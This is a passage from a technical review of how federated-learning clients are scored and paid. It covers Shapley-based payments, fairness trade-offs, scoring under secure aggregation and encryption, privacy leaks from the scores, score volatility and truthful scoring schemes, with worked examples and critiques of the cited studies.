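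Every rule in the table pays out the full $10,000, even if the model barely improves. Pandl, Leiser and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Systems for Trustworthy Medical Federated Learning*, avoid this by linking the size of the payout to the model's performance. If the pool is $P$ and client $i$'s Shapley value for AUROC is $\phi_i$, the client receives

$$R_i = \frac{\phi_i}{0.5}\,P.$$

The 0.5 is the largest possible improvement over guessing, so only a perfect model pays out the whole pool.

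They simulated six hospitals by splitting each of three public chest X-ray collections in two. The joint model reached an AUROC of about 0.82. From a pool of 60 units, the formula paid out 38 and returned 22. The two hospitals with data from the NIH collection received about 5.0 units each, those with CheXpert data 7.0, and those with MIMIC-CXR data 7.1. (The paper's text appears to swap the NIH and CheXpert payments, because the published Shapley values fit the formula only in this order.)

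If the hospitals had funded the pool themselves in equal parts, each would have paid in 6.3 units after the refund. The NIH hospitals would have lost about 1.4 units each, although both had improved the model. A positive score therefore does not guarantee a profit, though the hospitals might still accept the loss because they get to use the model.

The researchers also flipped up to 7.5% of the labels at one hospital in each pair. This reduced those hospitals' average payments by between 12% and 42%, so the scheme gives hospitals a reason to check their labels. Whether that reason is enough depends on how much it costs to have medical experts do the checking. The scheme has no rule for negative scores, which Pandl and colleagues leave to future work. None of their six hospitals had a negative score in the main experiments.

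### Paying for contribution and serving every client

*Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for achieving several kinds of fairness. Collaborative fairness means that clients who contribute more receive more, while performance fairness means that the model works about equally well for every client. A consortium can want both, but contribution-based weights may make the model worse for the clients who most need it to improve.

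The earlier one-parameter example shows the conflict. The best value is 8 for A, B and the validation set but −4 for C, and a client's loss is the distance between its best value and the shared parameter.

| Weights for A, B and C | Final parameter | Loss for A and B | Loss for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Based on contribution, with C at zero | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Chosen to give every client the same loss | 2 | 6 | 6 |

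To equalise the losses, the server has to give C half of the total weight, although weighting by contribution would give C none. If all the clients had the same best value, one model would suit them all and this conflict would disappear. The two goals can also be compatible when clients differ only moderately. *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation* (2023) reports that weighting clients by their estimated contributions improved both kinds of fairness on two medical datasets.

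The conflict is more direct when the model itself is the reward. Xu and colleagues argue that it is unclear how to convert data or gradients into money, so their method gives better models to better contributors. In each round, the server sends each client only the largest entries of the combined update and sets the rest to zero, removing more entries for clients with lower weights.

They demonstrated this on handwritten digits with five clients, three of whom had wrong labels.

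| Share of wrong labels | Average cosine score | Average share of update withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.342 | 1.1% |
| 0% | 0.331 | 3.5% |
| 20% | 0.194 | 34.9% |
| 40% | 0.088 | 67.6% |
| 60% | 0.043 | 83.0% |

A parameter $\beta$ controls how unequal the rewards are. They differ most at $\beta = 1$, the value used in this test. As $\beta$ increases, weaker contributors get more of the update, and in the limit every contributor gets all of it. Xu and colleagues describe this as trading fairness for equality.

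ShapFed also gives larger contributors better updates. *SI-ChainFL* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes access to the shared model depend on Shapley scores. Withholding a model may be reasonable among competing companies, but among hospitals it would give the worst model to the hospital with the worst data and harm that hospital's patients.

A consortium can avoid this by giving every client the same model and rewarding contributions with money. But payments can create inequalities too. Pandl and colleagues found that their model worked better for women and younger patients, and that hospitals with more of these patients often earned more. They warn that this could leave other hospitals with less money for equipment, which would harm their patients.

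Their remedy is to add separate pools that reward hospitals for reducing the model's bias by sex and by age. In one test, a hospital with only older patients received 22.1 units from the age pool, while one with only younger patients received 9.2. The formula compares each hospital with the one that increased the bias most, which always receives nothing from that pool. It therefore has the same weakness as subtracting the lowest score.

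### Use outside experiments

Contribution scoring has at least one documented deployment in healthcare. Liu, Chen and colleagues, some of whom had also developed GTG-Shapley, describe it in *Contribution-Aware Federated Learning for Smart Healthcare* (2022). Yidu Cloud, a Chinese health-technology company, began using the system in March 2021, and eight medical institutions in China used it to build models that support clinical decisions. The system scores each institution's contribution and sends the best-performing intermediate models back to the institutions for further training.

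The models' average accuracy was 2.62% higher than with the company's previous system. The training procedure also changed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the scores. The reported benefits are higher accuracy and faster scoring, not a better division of money.

Gauntlet, a system for training language models over the internet, has paid participants according to their scores. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds (*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, 2025). Anyone could join without approval, and the blockchain network Bittensor paid participants in tokens with monetary value.

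In Gauntlet, a validator applies only one participant's update to the shared model and measures how much the loss falls, rather than using leave-one-out or the Shapley value. Because these measurements vary a lot between rounds and the validator could test only five participants per round, it converts them into a rating, like those used to rank players of a game. It then multiplies the rating by a factor that reflects whether the participant trained on its assigned data. To set payments, it subtracts the lowest result from all the others and squares the differences. Squaring is meant to encourage people to run one strong participant instead of several weak ones.

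The 15 highest-scoring participants each get a weight of 1/15, and the rest get zero. The finished model did about as well on standard tests as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps.

Testing each update alone takes little compute, but it doesn't account for overlap between clients. In the five-client example, the clients' individual utilities are 10, 10, 6, −4 and −4. If payments were proportional to the squares of these utilities after subtracting the lowest from each, A and B would receive $3,984 each and C only $2,033, although C has the highest Shapley value. Gauntlet reduces this problem by assigning participants different portions of the training data.

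In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) later used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 were active in each round, and the server used updates from 16.9 of them.

These runs show that a system can score and pay strangers during a long training run. Unlike in ordinary federated learning, the participants trained on public text that the system assigned to them, so they supplied computing power rather than private data. A hospital consortium, by contrast, has to value data that only the hospital holding it can see. No federation appears to have publicly documented dividing real money among its members by leave-one-out or Shapley scores.

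## Scoring clients whose updates are hidden

Most of the scores described so far require the server to see each client's update. Many federations prevent this, because an attacker can sometimes work out training data from an update. The usual protection is secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. This also hides most of the information needed to compute Shapley values.

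### How secure aggregation works

*Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Pejó, Tótth and Biczók, 2020) describes a version in which each pair of clients agrees on a random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the noise cancels out. The table shows this for three clients with updates of 4, 4 and −2.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
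| Update | 4 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Number shared by A and B | +7 | −7 | | 0 |
| Number shared by A and C | +5 | | −5 | 0 |
| Number shared by B and C | | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| What the server receives | 16 | −1 | −9 | 6 |

The server gets the correct sum of the updates, so the shared model is the same as without the protection. But the server can't tell that C's update pointed the other way.

The server can therefore test only the old model and the new one, which correspond to the empty and full coalitions. Each client knows its own update, so it can test two more models by subtracting its share from the new model or adding it to the old one. Together, nine clients can test 20 of their 512 coalitions. Three clients can test all eight, so they could still calculate exact Shapley values if everyone reported honestly.

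Leave-one-out is also still possible, but each client has to calculate and report its own score. A client can therefore lie about its score, and every client needs a copy of the validation set, which it could secretly train on.

### Fair-Private

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose two scores that use only these coalitions. The first, Fair-Private, averages what a client adds when it joins last and what it adds when it joins first:

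$$\alpha_i = \tfrac12\big[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)\big].$$

It then rescales these averages so that they add up to the utility of all the clients together:

$$\text{FP}_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}\,v(N).$$

In the five-client game, this gives the exact Shapley values because no overlap involves more than two clients. The scores no longer match the Shapley values if a sixth client, F, joins with another copy of A and B's data.

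| | A, B and F, each | C | D and E, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining last | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Joining first | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | −2 |
| Fair-Private | 3.53 | 4.24 | −1.41 |
| Shapley value | 3.33 | 6 | −2 |

The averages add up to 17, but the clients together achieve only 12 points, so the rescaling shrinks every score by 29%. C loses the most, although its data don't overlap with any other client's. Each additional copy of A's data would lower C's score further, while C's Shapley value would stay at 6.

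Rescaling can also reverse the ranking. Suppose ten identical attackers replace D and E in the five-client game. Each attacker's average is −2, so the averages total 5 + 5 + 6 − 20 = −4. Dividing by this negative total changes every sign, so A and B get −15 each, C gets −18, and each attacker gets +6. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues handle a total of exactly zero but not a negative one. If the only goal is to find attackers, the server should use the averages without rescaling.

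They justify the rescaling by saying that no score can be additive, efficient and compatible with secure aggregation. This is true only if the score must also satisfy symmetry and the null-player axiom. The server could instead share the difference between 12 and −4 equally among the 13 clients, which would give A and B 6.2 each, C 7.2 and the attackers −0.8 each. This rule is additive and efficient, but it would also give a free-rider a share of the difference.

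### Everybody-Else

The second score, Everybody-Else, is meant to stop clients from inflating their own scores. Each client $j$ reports how much the others achieve without it:

$$r_j = \big[v(N) - v(\{j\})\big] + \big[v(N \setminus \{j\}) - v(\varnothing)\big].$$

A client's score is the sum of the other clients' reports, rescaled so that all the scores add up to $v(N)$. The idea is that the client being scored belongs to every group that the others report on, while each of the others is missing from one of those groups.

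Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give an example in which client A contributes nothing, B always adds 1 and C always adds 2. A reports 6, B reports 4 and C reports 2.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the others' reports | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Everybody-Else | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A free-rider thus gets a quarter of the total. The paper accepts this in exchange for resistance to manipulation, and argues that real free-riders would send noise rather than an empty update.

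The price rises with the number of clients. If the empty coalition has a utility of zero, then $r_j = 2v(N) - 2\alpha_j$, so Everybody-Else uses the same information as Fair-Private. When the $\alpha$ values already add up to $v(N)$, the score simplifies to

$$\text{EE}_i = \frac{(n-2)\,v(N) + \alpha_i}{(n-1)^2}.$$

Suppose nine clients divide $10,000 by this score, and one of them produced the whole improvement. That client is correctly ranked first, but it gets only $1,250, while the eight free-riders get $1,094 each.

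The protection against manipulation is also incomplete. A client's own report is left out of its sum but still counts toward the total used for rescaling. If A falsely reports 0 instead of 6, in effect claiming that the others would achieve nothing without it, its score doubles from 0.75 to 1.5. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues do acknowledge that a client can lower its rivals' scores. In their test with six clients, a single client's report made up 13% to 31% of another client's score. They suggest looking for anomalous reports or using the median report instead of the sum.

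### How closely the scores match Shapley rankings

The experiments used three medical datasets (skin lesions, brain scans and tissue slides) and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Nine clients held moderately non-IID data. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues ran each test ten times, calculated the scores in the tenth round, and compared the rankings with recombined and retrained Shapley values.

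| Rank correlation with recombined / retrained Shapley values | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.93 / 0.86 | 0.94 / 0.87 |
| Brain scans | 0.79 / 0.52 | 0.89 / 0.98 | 0.89 / 0.97 |
| Tissue slides | 0.55 / 0.75 | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.95 / 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 / 0.48 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.90 / 0.84 |

Both new scores beat leave-one-out on every dataset and needed only two model tests per client in each round. The recombined and retrained Shapley values agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.97, which is better than would be expected from earlier studies of recombination.

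Fair-Private's good performance has a mathematical explanation. Suppose we approximate the loss as a quadratic function of the parameters over the short distance that the model moves in one round. If removing a client means subtracting its share, the clients' effects interact only in pairs, and the average of a client's contributions when it joins first and when it joins last is exactly its Shapley value. Updates usually shrink as training goes on, which improves the approximation. The averages over the four datasets fit this explanation.

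| Rank correlation with recombined Shapley values | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private |
|---|---|---|
| Scored in round 5 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Scored in round 15 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 6 clients | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 15 clients | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Very different data (Dirichlet parameter 0.1) | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| More similar data (Dirichlet parameter 1.0) | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Leave-one-out declines much faster as clients are added, probably because a larger federation is more likely to contain others that can make up for a missing client.

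The results are less informative about payments because Jaramillo Velez and colleagues subtracted the lowest score from every score and divided by the mean before measuring the size of the errors. In the three-client example, this turns both the Everybody-Else scores and the Shapley values into 0, 1 and 2, so the error would be zero even though the free-rider gets a quarter of the total.

On this scale, Fair-Private and Everybody-Else should give identical scores whenever the totals used for rescaling are positive. But the paper reports an error of 0.11 for Fair-Private and 0.34 for Everybody-Else on skin lesions. Perhaps the scores came from different training runs, or the code differs from the published formulas.

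The study also includes a cosine score, whose correlation with the recombined Shapley values was between 0.00 and 0.21. This test may be unfair because the formula compares whole models, although the text describes a comparison of gradients. Any two models from the same round share nearly all of their parameter values, so their cosine is close to 1 whatever the clients did.

### Weighting and detection

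Jaramillo Velez and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 and skin lesion data to test whether the scores are useful in training. For the weighting test, they used the nine clients described earlier, which had increasingly random labels but otherwise IID data. After ten rounds, weighting updates by Fair-Private or Everybody-Else gave a better model than FedAvg, leave-one-out weights or cosine weights, and almost as good a model as recombined Shapley values.

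It is unclear how a real federation would apply these weights. Pejó and colleagues point out that under secure aggregation the server can scale only the combined update. Each client would have to scale its own update before masking it, and a client with a low weight could skip that step.

In the detection test, one of the nine clients flipped its labels, and the researchers counted how often it got the lowest score in ten runs. The two new scores again beat leave-one-out and cosine scores and came close to recombined Shapley values. With ten runs, each run changes the detection rate by ten percentage points. More importantly, the test assumes that a client that sabotages its data will still report honestly on its effect. The paper's threat model excludes malicious clients, so the scores are better suited to finding careless clients than saboteurs.

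### Testing overlapping groups

Another approach reveals a little more to the server. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) adapts group testing from medicine, where a laboratory mixes several people's samples and tests them together. The server puts clients into overlapping groups and uses secure aggregation within each one, so it gets one combined model per group.

Suppose one group contains clients A, B and D, and another contains B, C and E. If only the first group's model performs badly, B, C and E are probably honest, and the attacker is A or D. More groups would narrow down the suspects.

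In the experiments, 15 clients formed eight overlapping groups of four. The server tested each group's model on 100 labelled examples and sorted the groups into sets by performance and model parameters. It treated the best-performing set as free of attackers. It then estimated how likely each client was to be malicious, allowing for a 5% chance that any group's result was wrong, and excluded the clients it flagged from the rest of training.

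Overlapping groups can weaken privacy. If one group contained clients A, B and C and another contained only A and B, the server could subtract one sum from the other to get C's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the protection equals that of secure aggregation among $r$ clients, where $r$ is the smallest number of clients left in any combination of the group sums. Their 15 clients therefore had the same protection as under secure aggregation among four clients.

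They tried two ways of choosing which clients to flag. One sets a threshold on each client's estimated probability, and the other first estimates the number of attackers and flags that many clients. The table shows the results when five of the 15 clients labelled horses as deer, or melanomas as harmless moles. The attack's success rate is the share of horses or melanomas that the model misclassified in this way. For skin lesions, accuracy is the average over classes.

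| | Horses: attack success | Accuracy | Melanomas: attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38% | 78% | 39% | 60% |
| FedGT with a threshold | 5% | 77% | 18% | 55% |
| FedGT with an estimated number | 19% | 80% | 23% | 61% |
| Attackers known and removed | 4% | 81% | 20% | 61% |

The threshold stopped the attacks almost completely but excluded too many honest clients, which hurt accuracy most on the non-IID skin lesion data. Even with no attackers, it lowered accuracy on that data from 63% to 61%, though this result comes from a single run.

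These results required only one round of testing, which used about twice as much communication as an ordinary round. The method fails when every group contains an attacker, because the server then has no clean group to compare the others with. With five attackers placed at random, the chance of this was at most 20%.

### Inferring quality from who took part

If only some clients take part in each round, the server already receives the summed updates of different groups, and it can use them to estimate each client's contribution without seeing any individual update. Suppose A and B together improve the model by 5 points, B and C by 3, and A and C by 4. If the contributions are additive, A contributes 3 points, B 2 and C 1.

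Real training is much noisier, and improvements shrink over time. Pejó and colleagues therefore use three simple rules, in a method called Quality Inference:

- If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, everyone in it gets +1.
- If a round improves the model less than the next round does, everyone in it gets −1.
- If a round makes the model worse, everyone in it gets −1.

The method was tested over 100 rounds of image classification, with IID data and a different share of random labels for each client. The inferred ranking was better than chance in all 12 settings, but became less accurate as the number of clients rose from 5 to 100. Leave-one-out, which uses individual updates, ranked the clients more accurately.

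The rules exposed attackers only in small federations. With handwritten digits and a simple network, a client who reversed its updates scored −29 on average in a federation of five, while the honest clients averaged −3. In a federation of 100, the attacker averaged −9.8 and the honest clients −8.4. On colour photographs, a lone free-rider among 100 clients scored better than the average honest client, with both networks tested.

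Pejó and colleagues call this information leak "a bug, rather than a feature". A federation can close it by having every client take part in every round, by hiding who took part, or by adding enough noise to the updates. Any of these would also stop the server from scoring clients with this method.

Companies and hospitals usually take part in every round, so the rules would give them all the same score. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) solves this by applying the rules to FedGT's overlapping groups. It compares groups within a round and between neighbouring rounds, and changes the groups from round to round. The next table shows how well this method detected five label-flipping clients among 15 after 20 rounds. An F1 score of 1 means it flagged every attacker and no other client.

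| F1 score | Quality Inference on groups | FedGT in every round | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Skin lesions, non-IID | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

The combination was clearly the best of the three on the non-IID photographs. The cosine score did slightly better on IID data, but it needs individual updates. Every test included attackers.

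In a separate test of scoring, clients had different shares of wrong labels. The correlation between the combined method's ranking and the true order was 0.94 on IID photographs, 0.79 on non-IID photographs and 0.68 on skin lesions. For leave-one-out, the correlations were 1.00, 0.61 and 0.58. FedGT's own probabilities gave the worst rankings in all three settings, so a method that detects attackers well may still be poor at ranking honest clients.

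Changing the groups between rounds can weaken privacy late in training, as Xhemrishi and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the server sees the sum of A, B, C and D's models in one round and the sum of A, B, C and E's in the next. If the models have barely changed, subtracting one sum from the other leaves roughly the difference between D's and E's models, so the guarantee that the server sees only combinations of at least four clients' models holds only within a single round.

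### Calculating Shapley values under encryption

The server can also calculate the usual recombined Shapley values without seeing any update, if the clients encrypt their models in a way that still allows arithmetic. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) does this with homomorphic encryption. The server adds and multiplies encrypted numbers, and only the clients hold the key to decrypt the results.

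The simpler protocol, HESV, encrypts both the clients' models and the validation data. For every coalition, the server combines the encrypted models and runs the validation examples through the combined model one layer at a time. Some steps in a neural network are hard to compute on encrypted data, so after each layer the server sends the output to a client, which decrypts it, performs the difficult step and encrypts the result. Finally, the server gets the number of examples that the coalition's model classified correctly.

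The clients supply the validation data, which remain private. This would suit hospitals that can't publish a common set of patient records, although a client could still choose validation examples that favour its own data.

The main obstacle is computation time, because the server has to test every coalition under encryption in every round. Zheng and colleagues designed a faster protocol, SecSV, which uses two servers. Each client splits its validation data into two random-looking parts, as 7 can be split into 12 and −5, and sends one part to each server. The servers then only have to multiply encrypted models by unencrypted numbers, which is much quicker.

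If two models both classify an example correctly, SecSV also counts it as correct for their average, without testing it. In the experiments, SecSV was between 7 and 37 times as fast as HESV, with a limited loss of accuracy in the scores. Sampling fewer coalitions would not save much time, because a federation of a few organisations has few coalitions.

Both protocols assume that everyone follows the rules and nobody colludes. All the clients share one key, so a single client who worked with the server could decrypt every other client's model. If SecSV's two servers colluded, they could reconstruct the validation data. Even when these assumptions hold, the server learns the accuracy of every coalition's model, including each client's model on its own. A company that regards the quality of its data as a trade secret might object.

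### What the scores themselves reveal

A score can reveal information about other clients' data even if nobody sees an update. In the five-client game, client A can measure that its update alone is worth 10 points. If the server tells A that its Shapley value is 5, A can infer that another client has similar data. If A's leave-one-out score is zero, A can infer that the other clients can replace it completely. Competing drug companies might not want each other to know this.

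Watson, Yang and colleagues (2022) study this problem for individual training records in *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation*. Each record's Shapley value depends on all the other records, so publishing it can expose information about them. They use differential privacy, adding enough random noise that no single record can noticeably change the result. If one record can change a score by at most $\Delta$, the average size of the noise is $\Delta/\epsilon$, where a smaller $\epsilon$ gives stronger privacy.

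This works well when each record has little influence. Watson and colleagues show that for many learning methods, adding a record to $m$ others changes the loss by an amount roughly proportional to $1/m$. They can therefore estimate a Shapley value mostly from small coalitions, which use only a small share of the records, while adding relatively little noise. In their experiments, the noisy values kept the records in approximately the right order.

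Hiding a whole client is much harder. If B leaves the five-client game, A's Shapley value rises from 5 to 10. With $\epsilon$ set to 1, hiding whether B is there would require noise averaging at least 5 points, as much as A's score when B is present. A consortium could more easily hide whether a particular patient is in a hospital's data, since one patient among thousands hardly affects any score.

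High scores might also show an attacker which clients to target. El Mestari, Zuziak and colleagues tested this in *Can Contributing More Put You at a Higher Leakage Risk?* using membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given example was in a client's training data. The attack works because models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on. They tracked each client's Shapley value and the attack's success rate over 40 or 50 rounds, using four image datasets with five or eight clients.

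The results showed no consistent link between the two. When no client used differential privacy, their rank correlations ranged from −0.88 to 0.89. When some clients did, a weak pattern appeared in the early rounds, but only if the validation data resembled the clients' own data.

This is limited reassurance. El Mestari and colleagues would have accepted a link only if at least 95% of their tests were statistically significant. Of the 78 tests without differential privacy, 45 were significant, compared with about four expected by chance if the rounds were independent. But the rounds are not independent, because both measures drift as training proceeds, which can produce meaningless correlations. The published CIFAR-10 correlations are also identical with and without differential privacy, which suggests a copying error.

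The correlations also show only whether a client is easier to attack in the rounds when its own score is high. They don't test the broader question in the title, which is whether high-scoring clients are easier to attack than low-scoring ones.

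## How stable the scores are and whether clients can influence them

Before a consortium pays or excludes clients, it needs to know whether a second training run would give similar scores. Scores can change because training involves random choices, and because most fast methods sample joining orders, which adds error even when the updates stay the same. They can also change if the server combines updates by a rule other than FedAvg, which changes both the shared model and the coalitions' models.

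If the errors from training randomness and sampling are independent, their variances add up. Suppose training randomness alone gives a client's share of the credit a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and sampling alone gives it 4. The combined standard deviation is then 5 points. Drawing four times as many joining orders would halve the sampling error, but the total would only fall to 3.6 points. *Rewarding the Heroes* notes that sampling methods need thousands of evaluations to keep their variance under control. Five organisations form only 32 coalitions, so evaluating all of them avoids sampling error.

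### Volatility across aggregation rules

Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, compared eight aggregation rules in more than 20,000 training runs: FedAvg, four variants that add momentum or adjust the server's step sizes, and three robust rules (the median, a trimmed mean and Krum). They split each of two sets of colour photographs among three clients, and a set of handwritten digits and a set of clothing pictures among five clients each. They varied how unequal the clients' datasets were and how long each client trained per round, and used 70 random seeds for each setting. They calculated recombined Shapley values from every coalition, so sampling added no error.

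With three clients, a client's share of the reward could differ by as much as 50% of the total depending on the aggregation rule. FedAvg agreed with some other rules on most scores, but there were still differences of up to 30%. These are the extremes, and Krum probably accounts for some of them. The study compares different rules rather than repeated runs under one rule, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from ordinary training randomness.

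Geimer and colleagues argue that rules with the same training objective should give the same scores. This seems too strict if a score is meant to describe what a client did in a particular run, because a different rule produces a different run. Still, clients who know that the rule affects their pay have a reason to argue over it, so they should agree on one before anyone sees a score.

The study also measured how far the scores were from each client's share of the data. The table gives the average squared distance, multiplied by 100, on one of the photograph sets when clients made two passes over their data per round.

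| Dataset sizes | FedAvg | Krum | Paying everyone equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal | 3.71 | 22.71 | 16.67 |
| Slightly unequal | 0.86 | 7.14 | 2.15 |
| Nearly equal | 0.77 | 2.30 | 0.22 |

On all four datasets, when clients had nearly the same amount of data, equal payments were closer to the data shares than the Shapley values were under any of the eight rules. The comparison slightly favors the Shapley values, because the researchers stopped counting contributions after the round that gave the closest match to the data shares.

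### Averaging over many runs

In *FedRandom* (2026), Geimer and colleagues tried to reduce the volatility by averaging. The server picks one of five aggregation rules at random in each round, repeats the training run 30 times, and averages each client's share of the credit across the runs. They compared this with averaging one run under each of the eight rules, in 324 scenarios and more than 12,000 runs.

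The standard deviation between FedRandom runs was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, at most a quarter of the standard deviation between the eight rules. It is smaller partly because FedRandom leaves out Krum and the other two robust rules, which the eight-rule average included. Each FedRandom run also mixes the remaining five rules in similar proportions, so the runs should differ less than runs that each use a single rule.

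The gain in accuracy was smaller. The paper reports that FedRandom reduced the distance to the data shares by more than a third in half of all scenarios. But in its published averages, the reduction exceeds a third in only three of 36 settings, and the median is about 11%.

More importantly, consistent scores can still be far from the benchmark. On one set of photographs, three clients had nearly equal amounts of data, but the FedRandom scores were on average 0.34 away from the data shares. Scores of 61%, 20% and 19% for three equal clients would be that far off. Equal scores would have been at most about 0.05 away on average. Averaging over more runs would not help, because it reduces random error but not a consistent bias.

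Thirty extra training runs also take a lot of computation. Geimer and colleagues consider this acceptable for a few organisations with powerful computers, but the resulting model is no better than one trained with an established rule.

Scores can also vary between rounds of the same run. Pejo found that this variance was close to zero on census records and suggests that scoring a single round could be enough there. The variance was noticeably higher on images, particularly with non-IID data and few clients, as is usual in a consortium of hospitals.

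### A client with half of the data

Pejo and colleagues tested how scores respond to unequal amounts of data, using the five-client setup from their attacker tests but with non-IID photographs. They compared FedAvg with FedProx, which keeps each client's model close to the shared one during local training, and FedNova, which corrects for clients doing different amounts of local training. The table shows averages over ten runs.

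| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 18.5% | 51.1% | 14.0% | 6.1% | 10.3% |
| Cosine score, FedAvg | 17.0% | 55.6% | 12.8% | 5.4% | 9.1% |
| GTG-Shapley, FedAvg | 20.1% | 18.7% | 19.5% | 19.8% | 21.9% |
| GTG-Shapley, FedProx | 18.4% | 21.5% | 20.3% | 20.6% | 19.1% |
| GTG-Shapley, FedNova | 18.9% | 20.7% | 17.6% | 20.5% | 22.3% |

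Client 2 had half of the data. The cosine score gave it 56% of the credit, while GTG-Shapley gave it 19%, the smallest share of any client. Under FedProx, GTG-Shapley gave it the largest share.

Pejo and colleagues suggest that the cosine score measures the quantity of a client's contribution and GTG-Shapley its quality. The claim about quantity is plausible because the server weights updates by data size, so the combined update points mostly in the direction of the largest client's update. If the five updates were equally long and at right angles to each other, their cosines with the combined update would be exactly proportional to the clients' shares of the data. The actual scores involve a further transformation, so this explanation is only rough, but it suggests that the cosine score largely reproduces the server's own weights.

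The second half is harder to accept, because the same GTG-Shapley code gave its highest score to a client with 75% random labels in the label-noise test described earlier, so it did not measure quality there. The standard deviation between runs was 2 to 3 points, about as large as the differences between clients, which makes the results hard to tell apart from giving every client 20%.

Client 2 has 51% of the data but shouldn't necessarily get 51% of the credit, because extra data usually help less and less. If utility depended only on the amount of data and grew with its square root, client 2's exact Shapley value would be 44% of the total. If it grew with the tenth root, so that client 4 alone achieved about three-quarters of the full improvement, client 2 would still get 27%. If only the amount of data mattered and more data never hurt, the largest client could not come last. Client 2's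 low score must therefore come from its mix of labels, from noise or from the approximation. Calculating the exact values, which is feasible with five clients, would have shown whether the approximation caused the low score.

The two figures measure different things, and neither is a safe basis for payment. A consortium that wants to reward quantity could instead pay by dataset size, if it can audit the sizes.

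The effect of the aggregation rule is also less clear than the paper's discussion implies. The discussion describes a sizable change in the cosine scores under FedProx and FedNova, but no cosine score changes by more than 0.1 percentage points in the published averages for this setting. The GTG-Shapley scores change by up to 2.8 points, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference.

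### When honest reporting is a client's best choice

Many of the methods described so far let clients raise their scores without improving their data. The Everybody-Else score only partly limits this, so researchers have looked for scores that make honesty a client's best choice.

Zheng and colleagues study clients who divide their data into blocks, for example one per region. The clients retrain a model for each combination of blocks, and the server scores each block to decide which data to use in future. A client's score is the sum of its blocks' scores. The researchers call a score truthful if reporting honestly maximizes a client's own expected score and minimizes the other clients' expected total, given what the client believes about their reports.

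Their main assumption is that each client believes its full dataset produces the best model it can help to train. They also consider only linear scores, which are weighted sums of the coalitions' utilities:

$$\phi_i = \sum_S \beta_i(S)\,v(S).$$

The weights $\beta_i(S)$ determine whether a client has a reason to misreport. Zheng and colleagues prove that a linear score is truthful exactly when two conditions hold for every coalition that the client can influence during scoring:

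- If the coalition contains only part of the client's data, its utility affects neither the client's score nor the total of the others' scores.
- If the coalition contains all of the client's data, a higher utility never lowers the client's score and never raises the total of the others' scores.

In the first case, the client gains nothing from a false report. In the second, it wants the coalition's model to be as good as possible, and by assumption it believes that honest training achieves this.

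Their proposed score, Truth-Shapley, meets both conditions by working in two stages. The first calculates ordinary Shapley values among whole clients. The second uses another Shapley calculation to divide each client's score among its blocks, where the utility of a set of blocks is the score the client would have received if it had contributed only those blocks.

For example, suppose client A has two blocks and client B has one. A's first block and B's block are identical and worth 6 points each, and A's second block is worth 4. A alone reaches 10 points, B alone reaches 6, and together they reach 10, so A scores 7 and B scores 3. With only its first block, A would score 3, and with only its second, it would score 4. The second stage therefore gives A's first block 3 points and its second block 4.

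Truth-Shapley is the only score that satisfies efficiency and additivity while also meeting two fairness axioms, symmetry and a version of the null-player axiom, both between clients and between the blocks of one client. If each client counts as a single player, as in the five-client example, Truth-Shapley is the ordinary Shapley value. Leave-one-out scores among whole clients also meet both conditions. The problem that Zheng and colleagues solve therefore arises mainly when a server scores parts of a client's data separately.

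The experiment used three clients and data on apartment rents, bank marketing and a health survey. In 90 runs, one randomly chosen client reported dishonestly. Its ordinary Shapley value, summed over its blocks, rose by 106% to 210% on average, while its Truth-Shapley score did not change. The Truth-Shapley result follows from the design of the test, because the simulated client misreports only where the weights give it a reason to, and Truth-Shapley gives it none. The experiment shows that the other scores are vulnerable, but it doesn't test whether real clients hold the belief that the proof requires.

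Truth-Shapley also performed well when everyone was honest. On apartment rents, a model trained on the six highest-scoring blocks was 92.1% accurate, compared with 93.1% for blocks chosen by the ordinary Shapley value. With three clients holding four blocks each, Truth-Shapley needs models for only 176 of the 4,096 possible combinations of blocks.

The guarantee does not cover a client that wants to damage the shared model. It also protects only each client's total, so a client could still change how that total is divided among its own blocks. This matters if the server uses block scores to select data.

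### A hidden validation set

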